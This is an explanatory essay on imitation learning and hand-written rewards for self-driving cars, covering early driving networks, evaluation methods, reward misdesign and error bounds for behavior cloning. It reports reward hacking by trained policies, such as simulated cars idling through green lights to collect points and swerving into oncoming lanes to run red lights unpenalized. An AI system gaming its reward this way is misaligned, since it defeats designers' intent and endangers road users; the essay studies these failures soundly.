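# Imitation learning without a reward function: what it gains and costs in safety-critical control

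## The control problem and the role of the expert

Imitation learning methods train a machine to do a task from recordings of a person or program doing it. Engineers have used them for helicopters, robot arms and, most of all, self-driving cars. Other ways of training a controller need a formula that scores behavior numerically. Imitation learning does not, which saves engineers much difficult work but also removes the usual way to judge the result. This loss matters most in safety-critical control, where a machine's mistake can injure someone.

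### A drive as 6,000 decisions

A controller repeatedly measures a situation and responds to it. Suppose a computer drives a car for ten minutes, setting the steering and speed ten times a second. This rate is realistic. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) sampled their driving video at ten frames a second because a higher rate would mostly have added near-identical images. The number of decisions in the drive is the horizon of the task, H, so here H = 10 × 600 = 6,000.

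At decision number h the world is in some state xₕ, which comprises the car's position and speed, the course of the road, the other road users and anything else that bears on what happens next. The computer responds with an action aₕ, here a steering angle and a target speed. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, π:

aₕ = π(xₕ)

The policy is usually a neural network, a function with many numbers that training adjusts. Strictly speaking, its input is an observation, such as a camera image, rather than the full state. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) gave their network a single camera image and the car's speed and steering angle, and judged this close enough to the full state for following a lane. It would not be close enough at a junction where a parked van hides the crossing traffic.

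The action then helps to determine the next state:

xₕ₊₁ ~ P(xₕ, aₕ)

The sign ~ means that the outcome also depends on chance, such as whether the cyclist ahead swerves. Control differs from ordinary prediction because each action affects the next input. Unlike a program that mislabels a photograph, a car that steers slightly too far left changes the next image its camera sees. Small errors can therefore carry the car into situations that its training data never contained, a problem known as distribution shift.

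A reward function gives each step a number, rₕ = r(xₕ, aₕ). A crude one for the example would award 1 point for every tenth of a second in which the car stays in its lane and touches nothing, and 0 otherwise. The total reward of a policy is the sum over the whole drive, averaged over chance (E stands for that average):

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H]

With the crude reward, a ten-minute drive earns between 0 and 6,000 points.

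The expert is whoever or whatever supplies the behavior to copy, and πᴱ is its policy. A demonstration is a recording of one of its drives, ξ = (x₁, a₁), (x₂, a₂), …, with 6,000 pairs of state and action and no score attached. From a set of demonstrations the learner has to produce a copy, π̂, whose shortcoming theorists measure by the imitation gap:

J(πᴱ) − J(π̂)

This quantity is odd because it depends on a reward that the learner never receives and that perhaps nobody has written down. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) state the aim as performing close to the expert on an "unobserved" reward function. They also let the expert be any policy, good or bad. Suppose the expert earns 5,900 of a possible 6,000 points and the copy earns 5,840. The gap is 60 points, or six seconds of bad driving, but a copy with no gap would still lose 100 points, because the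 expert does.

The experts in this literature include people and programs. Bojarski and colleagues, at the chip maker NVIDIA, used human drivers who were told to stay fully attentive but otherwise drive as they usually do. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) used a program that drove a simulated car with access to the exact map and the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian. The networks that copied it received only a camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command.

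### Where a policy comes from

The oldest way to get a policy is to write it by hand. An engineer decides which features of the scene matter, programs detectors for them, and then programs how the detected features determine steering. Pomerleau, in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, gives the example of Ernst Dickmanns, a German engineer whose system tracked painted lane lines and drove at up to 60 miles an hour on the autobahn. It achieved this by specializing, so it could not handle most other kinds of road. Bojarski and colleagues mainly wanted to avoid this hand-programming and its growing collection of "if, then, else" rules. Rules can still outperform learned policies, though. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, cite a test on 28 kinds of safety-critical traffic events in which a rule-based planner succeeded 81% of the time and the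 best of 20 learned policies succeeded 62% of the time.

In reinforcement learning, the engineer writes the reward r instead of the policy, and an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest J by trying actions and favouring those that increase it. Kendall and colleagues used the car's forward speed as the reward and ended each attempt when the safety driver took over, so the total reward was roughly the distance driven without help. In the best of their runs, a small electric car learned to follow a 250-metre lane after 11 attempts and 15 minutes. A reward this simple suits a quiet lane, but it is much harder to write one that covers ordinary traffic and that an algorithm cannot satisfy through unwanted behaviour.

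Imitation learning uses demonstrations in place of the reward function r. Foster and colleagues give the usual motive, which is that for many tasks the desired behavior is simple to demonstrate but a reward that produces it is hard to design. Behavior cloning copies the expert's actions directly, while inverse reinforcement learning first infers a reward that would explain those actions and then optimizes it. Both assume, as the Stanford course chapter *Imitation Learning* describes the setting, that the demonstrations contain the reward implicitly. That assumption is generous, because a few hundred drives can show the expert's preferences only in situations that came up during them.

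### Failures too rare to show in an average

Good average performance is enough in most uses of machine learning, but not in driving, where the worst failures are very rare, very harmful and impossible to undo. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, estimates 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2025. If the ten-minute drive covers five miles, that is one death in about 18 million drives, or in roughly 110 billion decisions.

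Under the crude reward above, a policy that kills twice as often on the same roads would score almost the same. Even if every fatal crash forfeits all 6,000 points, the extra deaths lower the average total by about 0.0003 of a point per drive, which is too little to detect in any practical comparison of averages. Giving a death a huge negative reward would make the average depend on events that almost no data set contains. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) treats this rarity as the central difficulty of the field because most available data carry little information about the events of interest, so the amount of data needed rises steeply as those events get rarer. By March 2016, NVIDIA had collected 72 hours of human driving, which equals 432 ten-minute drives.

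Rarity is a problem for every source of a policy, but trial and error also has to produce failures in order to learn from them. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) calls it a crucial challenge to let a policy explore on real roads without damaging the car or anything else. For their experiment, Kendall and colleagues used a private road, a speed limit of 10 kilometres an hour and a safety driver with an emergency stop. They tuned the random disturbances that the algorithm added to its steering partly for the safety driver's comfort. In the run that learned from raw camera images, the car covered 299 metres in 35 attempts, an average of less than nine metres per attempt. Nobody could do this among pedestrians. Failures in a simulator do no damage, but training there requires trusting the simulator.

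Imitation learning avoids this problem during data collection because the expert does the driving. The problem returns when the learned policy first drives the vehicle.

### History: from ALVINN to DAVE-2

Camera-based driving networks go back to ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), which Dean Pomerleau built at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s to steer a converted Chevy van. His paper *ALVINN* describes training the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road images, each paired with the curve that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven metres ahead. These curves were calculated from the road's geometry, not copied from a human driver. After half an hour of training, the network steered the van along a 400-metre path through a wooded part of the campus at half a metre a second. Colleagues had spent many months programming and tuning a conventional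 system of similar quality.

Around 1990, Pomerleau used a human expert. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a person drove a van at about 4 miles an hour while the network learned to match each 30-by-32-pixel image to the driver's steering at that moment. After about five minutes of training, the van drove itself at up to 20 miles an hour, the most its hydraulics allowed.

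Two difficulties appeared immediately, and both remain. The first is that a competent driver stays in the middle of the road and so never demonstrates how to get back to it. Pomerleau shifted and rotated each image in software to make 14 altered versions, then used a simple steering model, rather than the driver's demonstrations, to calculate the steering that would bring the van back on course in each. The second difficulty appeared on a poorly defined dirt road with a ditch on its right. The network learned to steer by the ditch, and on the way back, with the ditch on the left, it swerved from one side of the road to the other.

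Pomerleau also wrote a rule by hand to choose between two learned networks. The road-following network had priority unless the obstacle-avoidance network called for a sharp turn. With this rule, a programmer had already specified that avoiding a collision takes priority over staying on the road.

Progress after ALVINN was slow. DAVE, a small radio-controlled car that a US defence research project had trained on hours of human driving by 2004, drove about 20 metres between crashes in complex surroundings. NVIDIA's DAVE-2, which Bojarski and colleagues describe, used essentially the same idea as ALVINN with far more data and computing power. Three cameras recorded the road, software again generated off-centre views with corrected steering, and training minimized the squared difference between the network's steering and the target. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about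 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another. If each takeover lasts six seconds, as the team assumed in its simulator, that is two takeovers in a ten-minute drive. This was a striking result for a network that nobody had explicitly trained to recognize lanes, but the system was still far from safe enough to operate without a human driver.

ALVINN could waver at a fork, where either road was correct. Codevilla and colleagues solved this problem in 2018 by giving their networks a command such as "left" or "straight" as an extra input, which determined the road to follow.

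### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares a policy's predicted actions with the recorded ones, and the predictions don't change what happens next in the recording. In a closed-loop test, the policy acts in simulation or in the world, and its actions affect what happens next. Open-loop tests are cheap and exactly repeatable. Closed-loop tests come closer to real driving, but for safety, any test in which the car may be allowed to crash has to be run in simulation. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a study of one closed-loop benchmark, says that safety confines closed-loop tests in general to simulation. That is a little too strong, since NVIDIA's car drove on public roads with a person ready to take over.

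Prediction error on recorded drives can be a poor guide to how well a model drives. Codevilla and colleagues trained 45 networks and compared each one's squared steering error on recorded drives with the share of trips it completed in CARLA, a driving simulator. Among the better half of the models, in a town absent from the training data, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39, where 1 would be perfect. Of two models with similar prediction errors, one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. A large but brief error barely changes an average over hours of mostly straight road.

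Much larger models have not closed the gap. In a study by Gao and colleagues, four leading models successfully planned 86–95% of turns in NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores a four-second plan made from a recorded scene. When the same models had to drive through turns in simulators built from real recordings, they passed between 9% and 68% under a more lenient rule, depending on the model and the simulator. The recorded human drives passed 88–100%. This is partly because an open-loop test examines a policy only in situations the expert reached, as the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out. Another survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), concludes that such a test cannot measure whether a policy recovers from its own errors.

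Some open-loop scores predict closed-loop driving better than others. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results for the same driving systems in both kinds of test. The distance between planned and recorded paths predicted closed-loop performance poorly, with a rank correlation of −0.36 over seven systems, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with better driving. NAVSIM's score did much better, with a correlation of 0.90 over eight systems. Eight is a small number, and the closed-loop score penalizes some of the same faults, which must account for part of the agreement. Path distance measures only how closely the policy matches the expert, whereas NAVSIM's designers specified what counts as good driving. Their score treats collisions and leaving the road as nearly disqualifying, and gives fixed weights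 to progress, comfort and the margin before a collision. It is effectively a reward function, used in testing instead of training.

Closed-loop tests also require such choices, because someone has to decide what counts as a failure. Gao and colleagues fail a turn if the car leaves the drivable area, causes a collision, stalls, misses the turn or never reaches the junction. A car that runs a red light can still pass, because their benchmark is about turning. That is sensible for their purpose, but passing would not show that a car is safe to drive. With behavior cloning, the copy can start driving before anyone has defined good behavior, which leaves open what anyone can promise about it.

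## What goes wrong when a reward is written by hand

To train a car by reinforcement learning, a designer has to reduce a whole drive to one number. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) explain why this is hard in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. The number has to account for progress, time, collisions, legality, fuel, wear on the car, the passengers' experience and the effects on everyone outside. The designer must measure each of these and decide how much weight to give it.

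Even progress is hard to reward well. If the reward is the share of the route that the car covers, a taxi service that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off. Knox and colleagues would rather use the service that cancels. Breaking the law is even harder to score, because the penalties include fines, lost time and perhaps prison, with no obvious conversion between them. Money could serve as the common unit. The US Department of Transportation already puts a dollar value on preventing a death ($11.6 million in 2020), but it is less clear what value to put on a passenger's fright when the car brakes late but doesn't crash.

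Passengers, manufacturers, regulators, cyclists and residents also want different things from the same car, and the right balance may differ by region. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether one reward serves these people better than another. They report that designers usually trained a policy, watched it drive and considered what in the reward might explain its faults.

Feedback also comes late. Much of the value of a drive depends on whether the car arrives, and by the end of a ten-minute drive it has made 6,000 decisions. The algorithm has difficulty working out which of them contributed to the result. Designers therefore tend to add smaller rewards along the way for behavior they expect to lead to a good result, a practice called reward shaping.

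### Points for the method instead of the result

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues and some from venues devoted to driving. They studied ten more closely and wrote to the authors for missing details, because only one of the ten had described its learning problem thoroughly.

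In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward included heuristics for good driving as well as outcomes. Some designers gave points for overtaking or for keeping away from other vehicles. Others deducted points for leaving the middle of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. The behavior each term encourages usually goes with good driving, but not always. A deduction for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving over when a pedestrian behaves unpredictably. Classifying a term as a heuristic takes some judgment, and Knox and colleagues left two further papers out of the count because the terms in those papers were defensible.

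Theorists have found ways to add shaping rewards without changing which policies are best, provided that the designer keeps them separate from the true reward. None of the eight shaped rewards in the ten close studies had that separation or a guarantee that the best policies would stay the same. One team reported that its simulated racing car missed the fastest line partly because the reward kept it to the middle of the track.

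Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all had used trial and error. They trained a car, disliked something about its driving, adjusted the reward's weights and trained again. This can produce a reward that works with a particular algorithm, length of training and set of situations, and nobody had examined what such a reward does under other conditions.

### How many crashes a reward allows

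Knox and colleagues found a more alarming fault when they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nearly everyone would prefer the parked car, but the crash scored higher under seven of the nine rewards for which they could estimate both totals. They could not make the comparison for the tenth because collisions were apparently impossible in that paper's task.

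The reward published in 2017 with the CARLA simulator gave one point per metre of progress and deducted 0.00002 of a point for a collision that wrecked the car. Knox and colleagues estimate that on a one-kilometre route, a car that crashed halfway would earn 501 points and a parked car would earn none. Another of the seven rewards was for a racing video game, so it shouldn't be judged by the standards of real roads.

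The two remaining rewards ranked the drives correctly, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk each one allowed. Setting out is a gamble between arriving and crashing, and staying parked is the safe alternative. If G is the total reward of one drive, there is some probability of arriving, p, at which the gamble and the safe alternative are worth the same:

G(parked) = p × G(arrival) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

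Solving for p gives

p = [G(parked) − G(crash)] / [G(arrival) − G(crash)]

At this indifference point, the car completes p/(1 − p) trips for every crash. The trip that ends in the crash adds half a route, so the distance per collision is

(p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of the route

An invented reward for the ten-minute drive, which covers about 8 kilometres, gives the car 10 points per kilometre, deducts 200 for a collision and gives 0 for staying parked. Arriving is then worth 80 points, and crashing halfway is worth 40 − 200 = −160. Driving and parking have the same expected score when the probability of arriving is p = 160/240, or two-thirds. At that rate, the car completes two trips for every crash and travels an average of (2 + 0.5) × 8 = 20 kilometres per collision. A car that crashes less often than once every 20 kilometres scores better than a parked one.

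The car earns back the 200-point collision penalty in 20 kilometres, even though the penalty is more than twice the 80 points for a perfect trip. With a reward this simple, the distance needed to offset a collision is the penalty divided by the points per kilometre. At 10 points per kilometre, the designer would have to deduct a million points per collision to require 100,000 kilometres between collisions.

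The published rewards allowed far more crashes than the invented one. One, for crossing intersections, gave 1 point for arriving and deducted 10 for a collision and a small amount for each moment that passed. On a route of about 20 metres, it favored driving over parking as long as the car collided less than once every 0.11 kilometres. For the strictest of the nine rewards, the threshold was one collision every 1.02 kilometres. Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Even the strictest reward would favor driving over parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. The estimate is rough, and the totals depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

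These figures do not predict how often the trained cars crash. In all nine rewards, arriving safely earns more than crashing, so the reward favors a safe arrival when one is possible. The fault matters when staying safe means giving up reward, for instance when the car must wait a long time for a gap in traffic, or when the only safe choice is not to set out.

Designers kept penalties small because a car that has just started training crashes constantly, and if each crash carries a large penalty, the best thing it can learn is to stay where it is. *DriveMind* (2025) describes cars that ended up at close to zero speed when their only reward was a penalty for collisions. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the true penalty at a level that people would accept, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the car improves.

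### Loopholes at traffic lights

Reward hacking means collecting reward in a way the designer did not intend. Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it blames the algorithm for correctly maximizing a flawed formula. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Roach, a widely used system for training simulated cars. Roach's reward includes points at every step for driving at the ideal speed, which hand-written rules calculate. At a red light the ideal speed is zero, so a waiting car earns points steadily with no risk of a collision. Traffic lights in the CARLA simulator are often red for a long time and green only briefly. Early in training, some cars stayed put through the green and collected points at the next red. Many later stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light, which made them more likely to catch a red one.

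*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) shows such errors in a recent system. The team, from the University of Tartu in Estonia, trained cars by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of the learner drive the other vehicles. The cars practiced on a detailed map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes, and the more closely studied of the two networks trained on the equivalent of 57 years of driving. Each car earned 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint and small rewards for staying near the middle of the lane, pointing along the road and keeping moving. It lost points for hitting a vehicle or the road edge, crossing a red stop line or accelerating too hard. The team varied most of the reward weights from car to car to produce a mix of careful and reckless drivers.

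The team then tested the policy in CARLA, with the weights fixed at their highest values, and inspected 110 red-light violations by hand. About 84% occurred because the training reward and CARLA defined a violation differently. The reward penalized a car if any part of it touched the stop line while the light was red. CARLA also records a violation when the light turns red before the car is fully inside the intersection, even if the car has already crossed the line. A car could therefore break CARLA's rule while following the one it had learned. Both definitions are defensible, but writing the reward meant choosing one, and the choice didn't match the test.

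The other 16%, or about 18 violations, were reward hacking. The stop lines on the map crossed only the lane leading into the intersection, so cars swerved into the oncoming lane, went around the end of the line and ran the red light without a penalty. A human driver would know without being told that this is worse than simply crossing the line. GIGAFLOW, a larger self-play system, ran very few red lights, even though the Tartu team believes its reward was very similar.

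Stop signs were a different problem, because the team had deliberately left them out of the reward. Its map did not distinguish them from yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu. In 62% of the 117 stop-sign violations the team watched, the car did not need to give way to anyone. In another 24% it gave way but stopped in the wrong place. In the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

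The team also staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line. The cars never collided, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome only once. The policy had learned to avoid collisions without learning who has priority. That may be good enough when every car runs the same policy, but a human driver on the main road would expect the car on the side road to wait.

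### Do better rewards avoid these errors?

These errors in particular rewards do not prove that a good reward is impossible, and Knox and colleagues do not claim that they do. To catch such errors, they propose eight sanity checks. Four can establish that a reward is faulty. In these, the designer looks for unsafe shaping, compares the reward's ranking of drives with people's, calculates the risk the reward allows, and looks for loopholes that trained policies exploit. The other four identify warning signs, such as missing or double-counted attributes, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

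Some of these checks take very little work. For example, comparing the reward for a crash with the reward for a parked car takes a few lines of arithmetic and would have caught seven of the nine rewards. Sisask and colleagues propose an obvious repair for the loophole in Tartu, which is to deduct points for driving through the intersection on red, whichever lane the car used to get there.

A loophole in a reward is much harder to find before a car exploits it. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) consider it impractical to check by hand whether a reward encourages unwanted behavior in a domain as complex as driving, and they found no other framework for validating rewards. The rewards they reviewed also had familiar faults. Most were plain or weighted sums, nine papers ignored comfort, and none adjusted the reward to the driving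 context. The simplest collision penalties were the same for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed. Knox and colleagues had already criticized some of these papers, so the findings are only partly new evidence. Abouelazm and colleagues would replace weights with a rulebook, which ranks rules by priority so that a car can break a minor rule to keep a major one.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) has since offered a measure of how well a reward's ranking of behavior agrees with a stakeholder's, which is close to what Knox and colleagues could not find. The measure is only as good as the preferences the stakeholder states.

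Designers have also caught loopholes before training. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) scores a planned path only at three and five seconds, using a measure based on human ratings. A policy trained on that score could plan almost anything in between, so the designers checked the path at every second from one to five during training. The reward in *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) is still a sum of terms for progress, speed, distance from the lane center and how the drive ends, much like those in the 2021 review.

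The best evidence that rewards can improve comes from Jaeger and colleagues. They replaced Roach's sum of terms with one main quantity, the percentage of the route completed:

reward per step = (percentage completed in the step) × (penalty factors) − (charge for a serious offense)

The penalty factors are 1 when a car drives properly and fall towards 0 for lesser faults such as speeding. A serious offense, such as a collision, ends the drive. A route contains only 100 points, so a car gains nothing by sitting at a green light.

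Roach's shaped reward produced better driving than the new reward when computing power was limited, but worse driving when training was scaled up. With a small batch of experience for each network update, Roach's reward led by 34 points to 21 on CARLA's 100-point driving score. With batches four times as large, it fell to 2 points and the new reward rose to 38. The new reward reached 64 after a few other changes and far more training.

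Yet this reward fails the simplest of Knox and colleagues' comparisons. A collision forfeits the rest of the route but subtracts only one point from what the car has already earned, so a car that crashes halfway gets about 49 points and one that stays parked gets 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept this penalty small on purpose, so that cars early in training would not learn to stay parked. Their final cars still hit other vehicles only about a seventh as often as Roach's did, because a crash loses them the points for the rest of the route. A reward can evidently train much safer driving and still give a car the wrong incentive when it should refuse to drive.

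The reward also needed more hand-written guidance than its simple formula suggests. One penalty factor depends on the distance from the lane center, because without it the cars ignored the lanes. In nuPlan, a second simulator, each scene lasts 15 seconds, and a car that finished its route early could lose no more points. This made the cars aggressive, so the team had to add a bonus for surviving to the end of the scene.

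Having a language model write the reward does not remove the difficulty. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which such models write a reward, examine the resulting behavior and revise the reward, using tasks from robotics rather than driving. One robot learned to scratch a patient's itch and scored well on the benchmark's own reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. In walking and crawling tasks for a humanoid robot, nine of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and human raters judged all nine unnatural, though there were only two raters. The researchers also programmed one robot to hop while facing backwards and another to rock in place. Both earned comparable scores, so the benchmark's rewards were at fault, not just the learning.

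In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggested treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, reliable mainly in the situations the designer had in mind. Under their approach, a machine should infer the real aim and act cautiously in unfamiliar situations. This still requires the designer to write a reasonable first attempt. Sisask and colleagues have not yet found a general algorithm that can tell whether a car has given way at a stop line. They suggest combining self-play with recordings of human drivers.

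## How copying works without a reward

Recordings of human drivers contain much of what reward designers struggle to write down. If the drivers give way at stop lines, the designers don't have to define giving way. Behavior cloning trains a model on these recordings to predict what a driver did from what the driver observed.

### Data, policy and loss

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the procedure. Engineers collect demonstrations from an expert, then choose a form for the policy and a loss function, which is a formula that measures how far the policy's actions are from the expert's. They then adjust the policy to make the loss as low as they can.

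NVIDIA's 72 hours of driving, sampled ten times a second, would yield about 2.6 million observation-action pairs. The form of the policy, usually a neural network architecture, determines which policies training can produce. Training selects one of them, π̂, which then drives without using the recordings again.

The simplest loss is the 0-1 loss, which is the fraction of recorded decisions on which the copy chooses a different action:

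L₀₁(π) = average of [1 if π(x) ≠ a, otherwise 0]

It suits actions that come from a short list, such as "brake", "coast" and "accelerate". Networks can't easily train on it directly, because a slight adjustment to a network usually leaves the count of errors unchanged and so gives no hint about which way to adjust next. It also suits steering badly, since a copy almost never matches an angle exactly. Squared error avoids both problems:

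L_sq(π) = average of (a − π(x))²

If the expert steers 3 degrees to the left and the copy steers 5, the squared error is 4. NVIDIA's DAVE-2 learned to steer by reducing this kind of error.

The log-loss is for policies that give each possible action a probability, π(a | x):

L_log(π) = average of log(1/π(a | x))

A copy that gave the expert's action a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 on that decision. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Foster and colleagues describe this logarithmic loss as ubiquitous in practice, and developers also use it to train language models to predict text.

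The log-loss has a convenient property that explains why cloning needs no model of the world. Under a policy π, the probability of a whole recorded drive is a long product:

P(x₁) × π(a₁ | x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | x₂) × …

The factors marked P describe how the world behaves, such as how likely the cyclist ahead is to swerve. They are the same for every policy, so they don't affect which policy makes the recorded drives most probable. Engineers can find that policy by minimizing the log-loss, without estimating P or the reward r.

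Current systems still train on observations and actions without scores. Park and Levine (2026) report in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that large-scale robots mostly learn by flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise into actions like the expert's. The network also predicts actions in chunks. In some of their experiments, a chunk was 25 actions, or half a second of movement.

### A bound for every reward at once

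A low loss means that the copy predicts the expert well. Most of the theory of imitation learning builds on a short argument for why good prediction should also lead to a high reward, even when nobody has specified the reward.

Suppose the expert is deterministic, meaning it always does the same thing in the same state, and the total reward for a drive lies between 0 and some maximum, R. Let e be the copy's 0-1 loss on new drives by the expert, which is the fraction of the expert's decisions on which the copy would have acted differently.

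A drive contains H decisions, so the copy disagrees with the expert H × e times per drive on average. The share of drives with any disagreement can't be larger than this average, because each of those drives adds at least one disagreement to it:

Pr(any disagreement) ≤ H × e

Suppose the expert and the copy drive the same route under the same random events, so the lights change at the same moments for both, and the cyclist ahead swerves in both drives or in neither. The two cars pass through exactly the same states until the copy first takes a different action from the expert. If that never happens during a drive, the copy receives exactly the same reward as the expert, whatever the reward function is.

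In the other drives, the copy may do anything after the first disagreement. It still can't fall more than R behind the expert, because every total lies between 0 and R. Putting the two cases together gives

J(πᴱ) − J(π̂) ≤ R × Pr(any disagreement) ≤ R × H × e

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for ordinary supervised copying worsens with the square of the horizon. This formula gives the same scaling when R grows in proportion to H. Foster and colleagues prove the inequality between the gap and the probability of any disagreement, and show that the factor H can sometimes be avoided.

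In the ten-minute drive, H is 6,000. If the copy disagrees with the expert on one decision in 100,000, then H × e = 0.06, and at most 6% of drives contain any disagreement. If disagreements were independent, the figure would be 5.8%. But they probably come in runs, because a copy that misjudges a roundabout will misjudge it for several seconds. If each run lasted six seconds, or 60 decisions, only one drive in a thousand would contain a disagreement.

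Under the crude reward of one point for each tenth of a second of proper driving, R is 6,000 and the gap is at most 360 points. The same copy also has a guarantee for every other reward. If the reward is 1 when nobody gets hurt during the drive and 0 otherwise, R is 1, and the copy hurts someone in at most six more drives out of every hundred than the expert does. The same limit applies to how often the copy arrives late. The designers of the rewards in the previous section had to choose between rewards and weigh them against each other before training, but nobody had to do either to train the copy.

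In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) describe the problem as a game. The learner proposes a policy, and an opponent picks the reward that makes the policy look worst compared with the expert. If none of the rewards available to the opponent scores the policy below the expert, the true reward doesn't either, provided it is one of them. In the argument above, the opponent may pick any reward whose total stays between 0 and R. A smaller set would make the learner's task easier, but someone would have to decide which rewards to leave out.

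For a ten-minute drive of 6,000 decisions, the guarantee is informative only when e is below one in 6,000. A copy that agrees with the expert on 99.9% of decisions, an excellent score in most of machine learning, still disagrees six times in an average drive. H × e is then 6, and a limit of 600% on the share of drives rules out nothing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also warns that low imitation error does not guarantee success once the copy is acting.

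The formula also counts any difference as a disagreement, even a steering angle of 3.01 degrees instead of 3. For a copy that outputs exact angles, e is therefore close to 1 and the formula is useless. Engineers can sort angles into bins and count two angles in the same bin as equal, or they can assume that the reward hardly changes when the angle hardly changes. Either way, they must judge how much precision matters, which may be different next to a cyclist than on an empty road.

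Human drivers aren't deterministic either. In a given state, a driver might turn left 60% of the time and right 40% of the time. A perfect copy would differ from the driver on 48% of visits to that state, even though the two drive equally well. The 0-1 loss is misleading here because the policy that minimizes it always turns left. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that minimizing the log-loss instead makes the copy choose each action as often as the expert did in the same state, if the policy is flexible enough. Foster and colleagues prove a guarantee for such experts as well, again for every reward with a bounded total, but it improves more slowly with data. Collecting 100 times as many demonstrations shrinks the guaranteed gap by a factor of 100 with a deterministic expert, but may shrink it by a factor of only 10 with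 a variable one.

For a deterministic expert, training on the log-loss also limits e. If the copy samples its actions and gives the expert's action probability p, it disagrees with the expert with probability 1 − p. Its log-loss, log(1/p), is always at least that large. An average log-loss of 0.00001 on new drives therefore guarantees a disagreement rate of at most 1 in 100,000. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) uses this relationship to connect older results, which count errors, with newer ones based on likelihood.

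### Harmless and fatal errors count the same

The guarantee covers every reward because it does not depend on what the actions lead to. Two copies that each disagree with the expert on one decision in 100,000 have the same 0-1 loss and the same guarantee, even if one sometimes brakes a tenth of a second early on an empty road and the other sometimes fails to brake for a pedestrian.

The log-loss also doesn't reflect how dangerous an error is, because it depends only on the probability the copy gives to the expert's action. Suppose the expert brakes gently and the copy gives gentle braking a probability of 0.99. The loss is 0.01 whether the remaining 1% goes to braking hard or to accelerating. Squared error, unlike log-loss, grows with the size of the deviation, but steering two degrees too far left produces the same error whether the left lane is empty or has a lorry in it.

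Four years after their first paper on this problem, Ross and Bagnell (2014) wrote in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* that most interactive imitation methods "neither require nor benefit from" information about what actions cost. A learned policy with limited capacity can't get everything right, and training without this information does not steer its errors towards places where they do little harm. They propose weighting each error by an estimate of the cost that follows from it. Even a crude estimate may help, such as one that assigns a very high cost to driving off a cliff. But someone then has to define the cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed.

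The formula still depends on the scale of harm, through R. Suppose a designer changes the crude reward to deduct a million points for a fatal crash. Totals now range from −1,000,000 to 6,000. Adding a constant to every total changes no comparison between policies, so R is the width of this range, 1,006,000. For the same copy, with one disagreement in 100,000 decisions, the gap is now guaranteed to be at most 60,360 points, about ten times the value of a perfect drive. The copy may still drive very well, but the guarantee is too loose to show it.

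Setting the reward to 1 for a drive without a death and 0 otherwise avoids the large number, but the difficulty remains. The formula then guarantees that the share of drives with a death is at most 6 percentage points higher for the copy than for the expert. American drivers are involved in roughly one death per 18 million such drives, so a copy could meet this guarantee and still be about a million times as dangerous as they are. To guarantee that copying adds no more deaths than human driving already causes, the formula would require the copy to disagree with the expert fewer than once in about 110 billion decisions.

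Real copies should do much better than these worst cases, since most disagreements are harmless. If engineers could show that at most one in a thousand drives with a disagreement ends in a crash the expert would have avoided, the 6% would fall to 0.006%, or one drive in about 17,000. But to show that, they would have to define what counts as a crash and work out what follows from each kind of error, which they don't have to do when they only clone the expert.

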